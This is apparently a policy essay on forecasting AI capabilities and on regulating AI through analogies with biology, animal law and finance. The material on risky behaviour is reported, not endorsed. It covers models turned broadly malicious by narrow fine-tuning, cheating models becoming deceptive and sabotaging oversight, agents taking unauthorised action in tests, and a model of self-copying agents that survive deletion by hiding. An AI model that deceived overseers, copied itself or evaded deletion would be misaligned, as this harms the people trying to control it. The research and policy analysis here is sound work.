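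Small choices could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, although the groups shared some training data. On a different test, which of two training sets looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from only two projects, and they allow that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable, as better methods did for training neural networks.

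More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size or design changes. This is useful within one company's project, but less useful to an outsider comparing companies, who usually doesn't know what data each used. Post-training adds to the difficulty because it can greatly change a model's performance with no extra pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation.

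Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. At each size, they varied only the random numbers that set the models' initial weights and the order of their training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and one that could not. The share that could do so rose gradually with model size.

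This can look like a threshold if researchers train only one model at each size. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. About 36% of the time, the two smaller models will fail and the two larger ones will succeed. A plot of those four results would show a sudden jump between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rose smoothly.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave its last layer new random weights 80 times and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the versions failed to answer in the right format. At 10% some failed and some succeeded, and above 20% all succeeded. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous score, so strict scoring did not create the split. *Evidence of Phase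 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, based on continuous measures of what happens inside them.

This is sensitivity to starting conditions, but much milder than in the map x → 4x(1 − x), because there are only two kinds of result and researchers can estimate the chance of each. Training 80 versions of a leading model to find out how often an ability appears would cost a company too much, so it sees only one draw from an unknown distribution.

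### Forecasting a jump from inside the model

Measuring the right thing may still give advance warning of a sudden change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, a model's ability to predict B after A when B followed A earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded when this component formed in each.

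Induction appeared a median of 975 training steps after that, so the component gave a warning of about 15% of the training run. Howe used half the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within it in all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The forecast was right for 10 out of 10 when he changed the model's width and the data, and for 9 out of 10 when he changed the artificial language. Watching the overall loss gave only about 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump had practically begun.

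To make the rule fail, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. He then trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten. A version that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, more than doubled the delay between the component and the ability, so Howe replaced the rule's fixed delay with a proportional one.

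His paper is a single-author preprint about very small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. For most abilities of a leading model, nobody knows which component to watch. But the result refutes the general claim that an ability that appears suddenly must be unpredictable.

### What deserves the name "emergence"

Complex-systems researchers object to AI researchers' use of "emergence" for a different reason. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a surprising jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last line, but no one would call its sudden success emergent.

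For them, the minimum requirement is a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what it does. An engineer can forecast the flow of water from its pressure and density without following a single molecule. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts leads to a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly, as when water freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
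- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- It can use what it learned from one task to do another.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems such as water, where complex patterns come from simple parts, from "knowledge-in" systems such as brains and language models, which take in complex information from their surroundings. A new ability in a knowledge-in system may simply reflect its data, so researchers have to look inside the system to see whether it has reorganised. One possible example of such reorganisation is a model that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and apparently formed an internal picture of the board, though a later study suggested that the picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues find the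 evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete.

Under their definition, emergence means that a simpler description of a system is available, and finding that description should make the system easier to forecast. Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas is a small example, since researchers who had identified the features for states could predict how the answer would change without following every weight. People who make the usual policy argument, that AI has emergent properties and is therefore unpredictable, are using "emergent" in Wei and colleagues' sense, in which unpredictability is almost part of the definition.

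### Steady totals and forecasters' errors

Since 2024 the overall progress of the leading models has been fairly regular. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that scores had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score.

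An earlier forecast would have been less accurate. Epoch AI found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low. Extrapolating the trend has worked well for about a year at a time, but it did not predict the acceleration.

A steady index also doesn't show which tasks a new model will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues recount that when the mathematician Terence Tao saw problems from a test called FrontierMath, he expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of the test, up from 2% for earlier models. A harder set, Tier 4, followed in July 2025, and the best model at first solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6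 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later.

Tao's underestimate was a common one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters can partly correct an error that keeps going in the same direction by raising their estimates, whereas a chaotic system would give them errors in both directions. The underestimates are therefore better evidence that people have had the wrong model of AI progress than that AI progress is impossible to model.

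These forecasts were mostly about test scores. A model that does well on a mathematics test may still be of little use to a company, so forecasts of AI's economic effects also need assumptions about how people will use it.

### A surprise from insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a clearer example of something most people did not expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

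Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They also made sets of 6,000 questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers. They tested the retrained models on 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes in the training data had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

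The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Text written by people rather than AI produced the effect only in certain conditions.

This resembles the correlated response to selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, in that training on one behaviour changed another. Someone who took the evolutionary comparison seriously might have expected training on insecure code to change some other trait too. But the comparison gives no reason to expect malicious advice rather than poor spelling. Predicting the malicious advice would have required knowing which behaviours were linked inside the model.

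Researchers have since partly explained the link. Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after training and searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active. They found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment and associated the most important one with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature sometimes revealed a problem before the 44 questions did. Further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

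Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62%. The researchers traced the features to web documents that included stories about villains and domination. This fits Boudry's view that models get much of their apparent malice from human stories.

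Forecasting which answers will go wrong is at an earlier stage. The misalignment affects some questions much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could predict, to some extent, how badly it would answer afterwards. If the result holds up, developers could estimate part of the damage before the narrow training, but only for the questions they think to ask.

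### Which forecasts have worked

The record is uneven, and the answer depends on what someone wants to forecast.

| Quantity | How predictable it has been | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text like the training data | Very, if the data and method stay the same | Before a training run, from much smaller models |
| Overall score across many tests | Fairly, except when the pace changed in 2024 | About a year |
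| Score on one named test | Unreliable, with a smooth trend on 18 of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined | Only where a trend has held in the same set-up |
| When a known ability will appear | Good in very small models, if researchers know the mechanism | The last sixth or so of the time before it appears |
| Side effects of narrow training | Poor at first, with some early warning now from internal features | Shortly before the behaviour shows up in tests |

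Average performance has been easier to forecast than particular abilities, as Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022. We would expect this of a complex system, but also of any large collection of partly independent results, such as a school's exam marks. Forecasting failures so far have mostly involved sensitivity to random starting points, a change of pace, and behaviours nobody had thought to test for. There is much less evidence about cascades or heavy tails, because those depend on how widely people connect AI systems to one another and to things like power grids.

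An official can get a useful forecast of whether next year's best models will be more capable overall by extending the trend. To find out whether one of them will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, she would also need measurements of how often current models succeed at each step of the attack, and a test of the new model before its release.

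## Rules on copying, containment and release

Officials can restrict who copies an AI model and where it runs, and decide who pays for any damage, even if they cannot predict exactly what the model will do. Governments already have such rules for dangerous living things. Customs officers confiscate seeds, laboratories keep viruses behind airlocks, and a zoo has to pay if its tiger injures a visitor. Several proposals for AI borrow from these rules, and each depends on AI resembling a living thing in a particular respect.

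### Who may make copies

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI "reproduction" to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. This could happen even if the system were neither clever nor hostile, just as water hyacinth can cover a lake and deprive the fish of oxygen.

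The argument is weak where it says "sooner or later". A population that kept growing would eventually compete with people, but most populations reach some other limit first. AI copies need computers and electricity, and the owner of the computers may notice the added expense.

A group of Chinese and Western researchers had proposed a similar rule in March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for research on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things AI should never do. The first is to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance",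 which includes creating systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line.

The Beijing rule applies to AI systems that copy themselves, so a person who downloads a model does not break it. Müller and colleagues' rule would also cover that person. The Beijing rule is stricter in another way. Under it, no system should be *able* to copy itself, so a developer could not comply just by showing that a model had never tried to.

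Either rule needs a definition of copying. Cloud software automatically starts more copies of a chatbot when demand rises, and some agents start other agents to share their work. Someone has approved the arrangement in advance, but nobody approves each copy. If advance approval is enough, the rule allows a great deal of unsupervised copying, but requiring approval for each copy would ban ordinary practice.

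Rana and Singh complain that regulators cannot enforce such proposals without measurable thresholds, and suggest conditions for release. An agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should digitally sign each variant so that they can revoke it, and test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations. These conditions are much easier to check than "complete control", but revoking a signature stops an agent only on machines whose owners check signatures.

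### What replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights, gain access to computers, install itself on them and keep that access. The test tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on a cloud computer.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the institute's 20 replication tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

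AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than their real equivalents and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 94%, although repeated failures might alert someone.

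AISI also found no evidence that models attempt to replicate spontaneously. This is hard to reconcile with Müller and colleagues' claim that AI systems have already done so without explicit prompting. The two may differ partly in what they count as a prompt, because an experimenter can give an agent a task that copying itself would help it complete, without ever mentioning copying.

Newer tests suggest that the skills have continued to improve. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports experiments, published by Anthropic in October 2026, that tested whether models could break into poorly secured household devices, copy themselves there and continue spreading. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with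 some of the security removed. Anthropic estimated that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but the security steps removed from the tests may be the hardest ones.

### What the rules mean for open models

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so people can copy it whether or not it can copy itself. A government that wanted complete central control of copying would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, and it still could not control the copying of those already public.

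A milder rule would let people share weights but require cloud companies to identify their customers and watch for agents that rent computers on their own. This would make it harder for a model to spread through rented machines, but it would do nothing about stolen ones. Developers could also try to remove dangerous abilities before release, much as American states let people stock lakes with grass carp that breeders have made sterile. In October 2026, AISI tested a version of this on open-weight models that work with proteins, by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. The filtering was effective, but further training might restore what it had removed, whereas a lake owner cannot reverse a carp's sterility.

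A ban on publishing model weights would also prevent some outside research. Vetter and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to particular training documents by studying four open-weight models. Outsiders could not have done this with models available only through a company's website.

The ban might mainly give defenders more time. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applies to replication, defenders will have less than a year between the first closed model that can spread by itself and an open one that nobody can recall. They could use that time to fix insecure devices, whether or not a ban extended it.

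### Why imperfect suppression can backfire

Müller and colleagues want control to be complete because they think incomplete control would select for AI systems that evade it. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and an attempt to delete self-copying AI systems would likewise leave behind those best at avoiding deletion. In the April paper, which Boudry quotes, they say this will happen with any control that is not "100% efficient".

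Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are loose on the internet, along with one variant that is good at hiding. In each round, defenders delete 90% of the ordinary copies but have only a 10% chance of deleting any resistant one. Each survivor then makes four more copies of itself. The ordinary population shrinks by half each round (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), while the resistant one grows on average by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 × 5). The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies therefore rises ninefold each round:

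resistant / ordinary after t rounds = (1 / 1,000,000) × 9ᵗ

| Round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 20 | 250,020 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 62,500 | 410 | 62,910 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 8,304 | 23,929 | 35% |
| 8 | 3,906 | 168,151 | 172,057 | 98% |

The defenders appear to be winning for six rounds, as the number of copies falls by almost 98%. The number then rises again, and nearly all the remaining copies are of the kind the defenders cannot delete.

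The example assumes that a resistant variant exists. If every copy is exact and none is resistant at the start, the same defenders will have deleted practically all of them after about 20 rounds. If each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being resistant, the chance that at least one resistant copy appears before the ordinary copies die out is about 55%. Exact digital copying therefore helps defenders, but an agent that could work out how to hide would not need a copying error to become resistant.

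Control doesn't have to be perfect, either. It only has to keep the average number of surviving descendants per copy below one. In the example, a second, independent measure that deleted 80% of the surviving resistant copies would cut their growth factor from 4.5 to 0.9, and they would die out too. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once because a microbe that resists one will probably still be vulnerable to another. The biology supports using several different defences from the start more than demanding a single perfect one. They must work in different ways, because one trick might defeat two similar defences.

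### The record of computer viruses

Boudry accepts much of the resistance argument. He thinks feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eradicate, and notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. He also thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. He thinks an AI system could win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

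The history of computer viruses is the best precedent available, since they copy themselves across the internet, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophic virus were the same every year, 40 years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance as high as 7%.

The precedent may also fail because people have done most of the adapting on both sides. An ordinary virus usually fails on a device its author did not plan for, and the author has to write a new version. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned that an AI system could work out how to attack an unfamiliar device by itself, and that such a system would have no central off switch. Defenders have sometimes relied on one, as in 2017, when a researcher stopped most of the spread of the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

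Other differences favour the defenders. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes up 15 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to send over a connection of 10 megabits per second. Anthropic also expects AI replicators to spread slowly. Defenders will also have their own AI systems, which Boudry thinks they will need to hunt down the feral ones. His forecast of a stalemate therefore depends on the defenders' systems remaining capable and obedient.

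### Safety levels borrowed from laboratories

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, modelling them loosely on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for microbes. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for microbes such as Marburg virus, which often kills and has no approved vaccine. Staff at Level 4 wear pressurised suits or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

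In Anthropic's scheme, level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including the chatbots of the time. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks did, or if it showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left level 4 and above to be defined later. The ability to replicate autonomously was originally one sign of level 3, but in 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that would lead to further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger protections.

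Anthropic borrowed the idea that precautions should increase with danger and be ready before they are needed. It promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for the existing safeguards. In May 2025 it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic's policy lacks the kind of evidence behind biosafety levels. Microbiologists classify most microbes from a record of infections, which shows how each one spreads and whether any treatment works. A developer has to classify a new model before it has any such record, and users may later add tools that make it more dangerous. The purpose also differs, because a laboratory tries to keep Marburg virus inside the building, whereas Anthropic wants to sell its models to the public. Only Anthropic's rules against the theft of model weights resemble laboratory containment, and it needed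 separate rules for models in public use. The American government inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, but Anthropic wrote its own policy, judged its own compliance and could change the rules.

Anthropic changed its safety rules in February 2026. The new version is built around "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

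If a rival laboratory started handling Marburg virus on an open bench, a biosafety officer would still not let staff do the same. The exception makes more sense in an arms race, where a careful company that stops may just let a careless one take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, which is the kind of competitive pressure Hendrycks warned about. The change removed the rule that work stops when containment is inadequate, which was the part of the scheme most like biosafety.

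The laboratory comparison is still useful for thinking about testing, because a test can itself cause harm. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham that studied the virus. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. A regulator that demands more tests of dangerous abilities also needs rules about where developers may run them.

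### Who pays when the animal escapes

The law on keeping animals deals with animals whose behaviour their owners cannot fully predict. In England, the Animals Act 1971 treats a species as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or would probably cause severe damage if they caused any. With a few exceptions, the keeper of such an animal is liable for the damage it does, even if she was careful. The owner of a dog or a horse is usually liable under the Act only if she knew the animal had a dangerous characteristic that was unusual for its kind or appeared only in particular circumstances. She may also be liable for negligence. American law makes a similar distinction, though many states have made dog owners strictly liable for bites.

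The stricter rule applies however tame a particular animal is. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth with people inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a class are dangerous.

If such a rule applied to AI, a victim would not have to prove that the developer could have foreseen what an opaque model would do. The law is more lenient about dogs because people have lived with them for thousands of years. Nobody has comparable experience of a newly released model, so Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication is not enough to justify the same leniency for AI. It would make sense to put new kinds of powerful agent under the strict rule first and move them to the lenient one as evidence accumulates. That would be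 harder than it is for animals, because a company can change a model's behaviour overnight, while an animal species stays much the same.

Under the Act, the keeper of an animal that escapes also remains its keeper until somebody else takes it over. By analogy, a company whose agent copied itself onto other people's computers would be liable for any damage the copies did. But someone who downloaded an open-weight model would become its new keeper, and the developer would no longer be liable.

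Animal law is a reasonable model for the liability of people who run AI agents, but it seems wrong for developers, because they design their systems and a zoo does not design its animals. A developer's liability should look more like a manufacturer's. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems, arguing that engineering something brings a different kind of responsibility from the one people have towards evolution.

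Neither kind of liability can deal with the worst cases. A company worth £10 billion that caused £1 trillion of damage could pay for only 1% of it, and a court could not compensate anyone for the collapse of society.

### How much precaution

For threats on that scale, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This rule is modest because it still requires a measure to be worth its cost. They then argue for a much stricter one: when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

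They support their sense of urgency by noting that Hendrycks shares their intuition. His agreement adds less support than it seems to, because they cite and partly rely on his evolutionary argument. Boudry asks whether machine learning experts are the right people to judge what it means for a system to have goals, a question that psychologists and biologists have studied for longer.

His main objection is that precaution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He also criticises Denmark and other countries for suspending AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over a risk of blood clots, when Covid caused far more of them. But the harm a precaution does depends on the alternatives, and the Danish case is less clear than he suggests because Denmark had other vaccines and few infections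 at the time.

Boudry's objection works against a rule of avoiding any technology for which someone can imagine a disaster, which is not what the Rio wording requires. The objection has more force against Müller and colleagues' worst-outcome rule, which ignores probability. Suppose the collapse of society would cost 1,000 trillion dollars. By expected cost, a safeguard that costs a billion dollars is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of collapse by more than one in a million. Halting AI development at a cost of 10 trillion dollars would have to lower the chance by more than one in a hundred to be worthwhile. The worst-outcome rule would recommend both, even if each lowered the chance by only one in a trillion.

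The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, proposed a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this principle, people who face a possible catastrophe but cannot give it a meaningful probability should pay special attention to the worst case. They should also consider the burdens of the precautions and whether they create new dangers. Boudry concedes that if the more worried experts are right, even enormous benefits from AI would not justify risking civilisation.

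Sunstein's version is more useful because it separates policies that Müller and colleagues' rule combines. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves onto other people's computers would do very little harm, since such agents have few legitimate uses, and Boudry supports it despite his doubts about the principle. A ban on publishing powerful open models would do more harm, including the loss of independent research, and would leave a few companies in control of the technology. Its advocates would therefore have to show that it prevents more danger than it creates.

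## Rules for a system that cannot be forecast in detail

A ban on self-copying agents addresses a danger that people have already thought of, but some writers who see AI as a complex adaptive system want rules that would also work against dangers nobody has listed. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) is a detailed early proposal for such rules. The Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister of India, of which Sanyal is a member, published it as a working paper. It is advice with no legal force, and according to a note at the front, neither the council nor the Indian government endorses its facts or opinions.

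### Five principles from the stock market

Sanyal and colleagues object to the usual practice of estimating a system's risks before anyone uses it and setting the rules to match, as the EU does when it sorts uses of AI into risk classes. They think such classes cannot be reliable, because a small change in one part of AI can have large effects elsewhere. For example, a developer may use one program to search for the best facial recognition design. If that program develops unexpectedly, the recognition system may change drastically.

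The example shows that a design process can be hard to forecast, but the developer can still test the finished recognition system before selling it. The argument works better for harms that arise after release, when many systems react to one another and testing one does not show what they will do together.

Instead of risk classes, Sanyal and colleagues propose five principles, which they compare to the regulation of financial markets:

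| Principle | What it would mean for AI | Counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and partitions | Limits on what a system may do, and barriers that stop a failure from spreading to other systems | Limits on borrowing and exposure |
| Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints | Ways for people to stop a system, and approval by several qualified people before a high-risk action | Circuit breakers that halt trading, and bankruptcy |
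| Transparency | Open licences for core algorithms, standard factsheets and regular audits | Audited accounts and disclosure |
| Distinct accountability | Clear rules on who is liable, and mandatory incident reports | Personal liability for company boards |
| A specialist regulator | An expert body with wide powers and a national register of algorithms | India's SEBI and America's SEC, which oversee securities markets |

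Circuit breakers show why the financial model is attractive. For most of the trading day on American exchanges, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Nobody has to know why prices are falling. The pause gives traders time to check the news, and it interrupts automatic selling that would otherwise trigger more of the same. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020. But Chinese officials suspended their new circuit breaker in January 2016 after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. Traders may have rushed to sell before it tripped.

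Sanyal and colleagues say that financial regulation has "proven effective" over decades, but expert regulators and audited accounts did not prevent the 2008 crisis. A circuit breaker also needs a constantly updated measure, such as an exchange's index, and one place where a halt takes effect. AI as a whole has neither, since no single number measures the harm it is doing and nobody can halt every copy of an open model. Circuit breakers are more practical within one company's service. A company could, for instance, suspend an agent that suddenly made a hundred times as many payments as usual.

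The five principles don't remove the need to assess risk. Sanyal and colleagues call themselves "agnostic to risk assessment", but they want extra approval for high-risk actions and would sort "sectors and apps by risk level". This requires a cruder assessment, which is an advantage because an official can know that a power grid failure would be worse than a failure in a film recommendation service without knowing how either would fail.

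### What India took up

In *CAS Regulations for AI*, a columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint welcomes the idea of an agile regulator but thinks the rest of the proposal ignores how people build AI. The column calls partitions "virtually impossible to implement", because developers assemble their products from shared modules. A power company could still separate its AI from everything else, but it would have to build the system from scratch. Shared modules also make it hard to assign blame. Services such as Zapier let people with no coding skills connect one company's AI to another's software, so a bad outcome may not be any one party's fault. The columnist doubts that people can oversee machines that react faster than they do, and would not give up a more accurate way of detecting fatal diseases just because nobody could explain it.

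The objection to partitions is stronger inside deep-learning models, where Sanyal and colleagues want some of them. A single neuron in such a model often takes part in unrelated tasks, so there is no obvious place to put a partition. Partitions between running systems are more feasible. Two hospitals can use the same open model on separate computers, with no connection through which a failure in one could reach the other. But somebody has to check that the partitions work, since the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test communicated even though the company had meant to isolate them.

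The Indian government was divided over how much to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) presented the working paper as an example of the view that AI needs more regulation, while the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology favoured a "light touch approach". In November 2025, a committee that the ministry set up published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which are much closer to the ministry's view and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now.

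The guidelines recommend a group to coordinate policy, but leave enforcement to each sector's existing regulators. Like the working paper, they call for a national database of AI incidents, but they would encourage companies to report by removing the threat of penalties instead of making reports mandatory. They also recommend regular reviews and human oversight at critical decision points. Contrary to the approach of Sanyal and colleagues, they propose assessing and classifying AI risks using evidence of harm in India. The recommendations in PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's official summary, do not include partitions.

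The overlap is weak evidence that the working paper influenced the guidelines, because the committee adapted its seven guiding principles from a report for India's central bank, and many countries already use incident reports and human oversight. Sanyal was still making his case in July 2025, when Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025) reported his call for an AI regulator modelled on financial regulators.

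### When to act, and on how much evidence

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early and on a large scale, to keep revising their rules, and to require less evidence when a danger could spread quickly. They take the argument for acting early from public health. Closing a border does most good before a virus arrives, when officials know least about it, so the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves.

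One proposal would let a regulator tighten a safety standard as soon as the first results of a test reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report. The argument is that the harm from delay often compounds, while the harm from acting early usually just adds up.

Suppose an early test suggests that criminals can trick a popular agent into revealing bank details, and the full report will take ten days. Suspending the agent for that long would cost £2 million. If the fault is real, 10 customers have already lost £10,000 each. If the criminals are sharing the trick and the number of victims doubles every day, there will be 10,240 victims when the report arrives, and waiting will have cost about £102 million. Suspension then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the fault is real is above about 2%. If there are only 10 new victims a day, waiting costs £1 million, and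 suspension costs more than it saves even if the fault is certain.

So the right threshold depends on how fast the harm grows. In an epidemic, officials can estimate this by counting cases, but nobody may be counting the victims of a new AI fault. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely a system is connected to others, which an official can check before anything goes wrong. It also matters whether a company can undo a release. It can withdraw a chatbot on the day the report arrives, but it cannot recall published weights. The comparison with closing a border therefore fits the release of an open model better.

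Kolt and colleagues take from environmental policy the practice of revising rules in response to results while the overall goals stay the same. They differ from Sanyal and colleagues on the role of people, arguing that manual oversight may be too slow when a fault affects a very large number of users and institutions, and that regulators may have to rely on automated oversight despite its own risks. A circuit breaker is a compromise in which people choose the threshold in advance and a machine applies it.

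### Who is responsible

Sanyal and colleagues want every failure to be traceable to a particular person or organisation. Janssen's *Responsible governance of generative AI* (2025) starts from the same view of AI but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Janssen treats the staff, data, software and suppliers of an organisation that uses AI as one complex adaptive system, which managers can guide but not control. Janssen advises managers to simplify the system before trying to govern it, then to rely on a few simple principles, such as evaluating an AI system's effect on society before releasing it.

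Because nobody understands the whole system, Janssen proposes that the developer, the supplier and the organisation using the AI accept joint accountability for the result. This might lead them to abandon some projects, but it might also lead each of them to leave the checking to the others. Many legal systems deal with this problem through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leaves that company to recover the others' shares. The victim does not have to work out which module failed, and each company has a reason to watch its partners. Joint and several liability would also meet part of the Mint columnist's objection.

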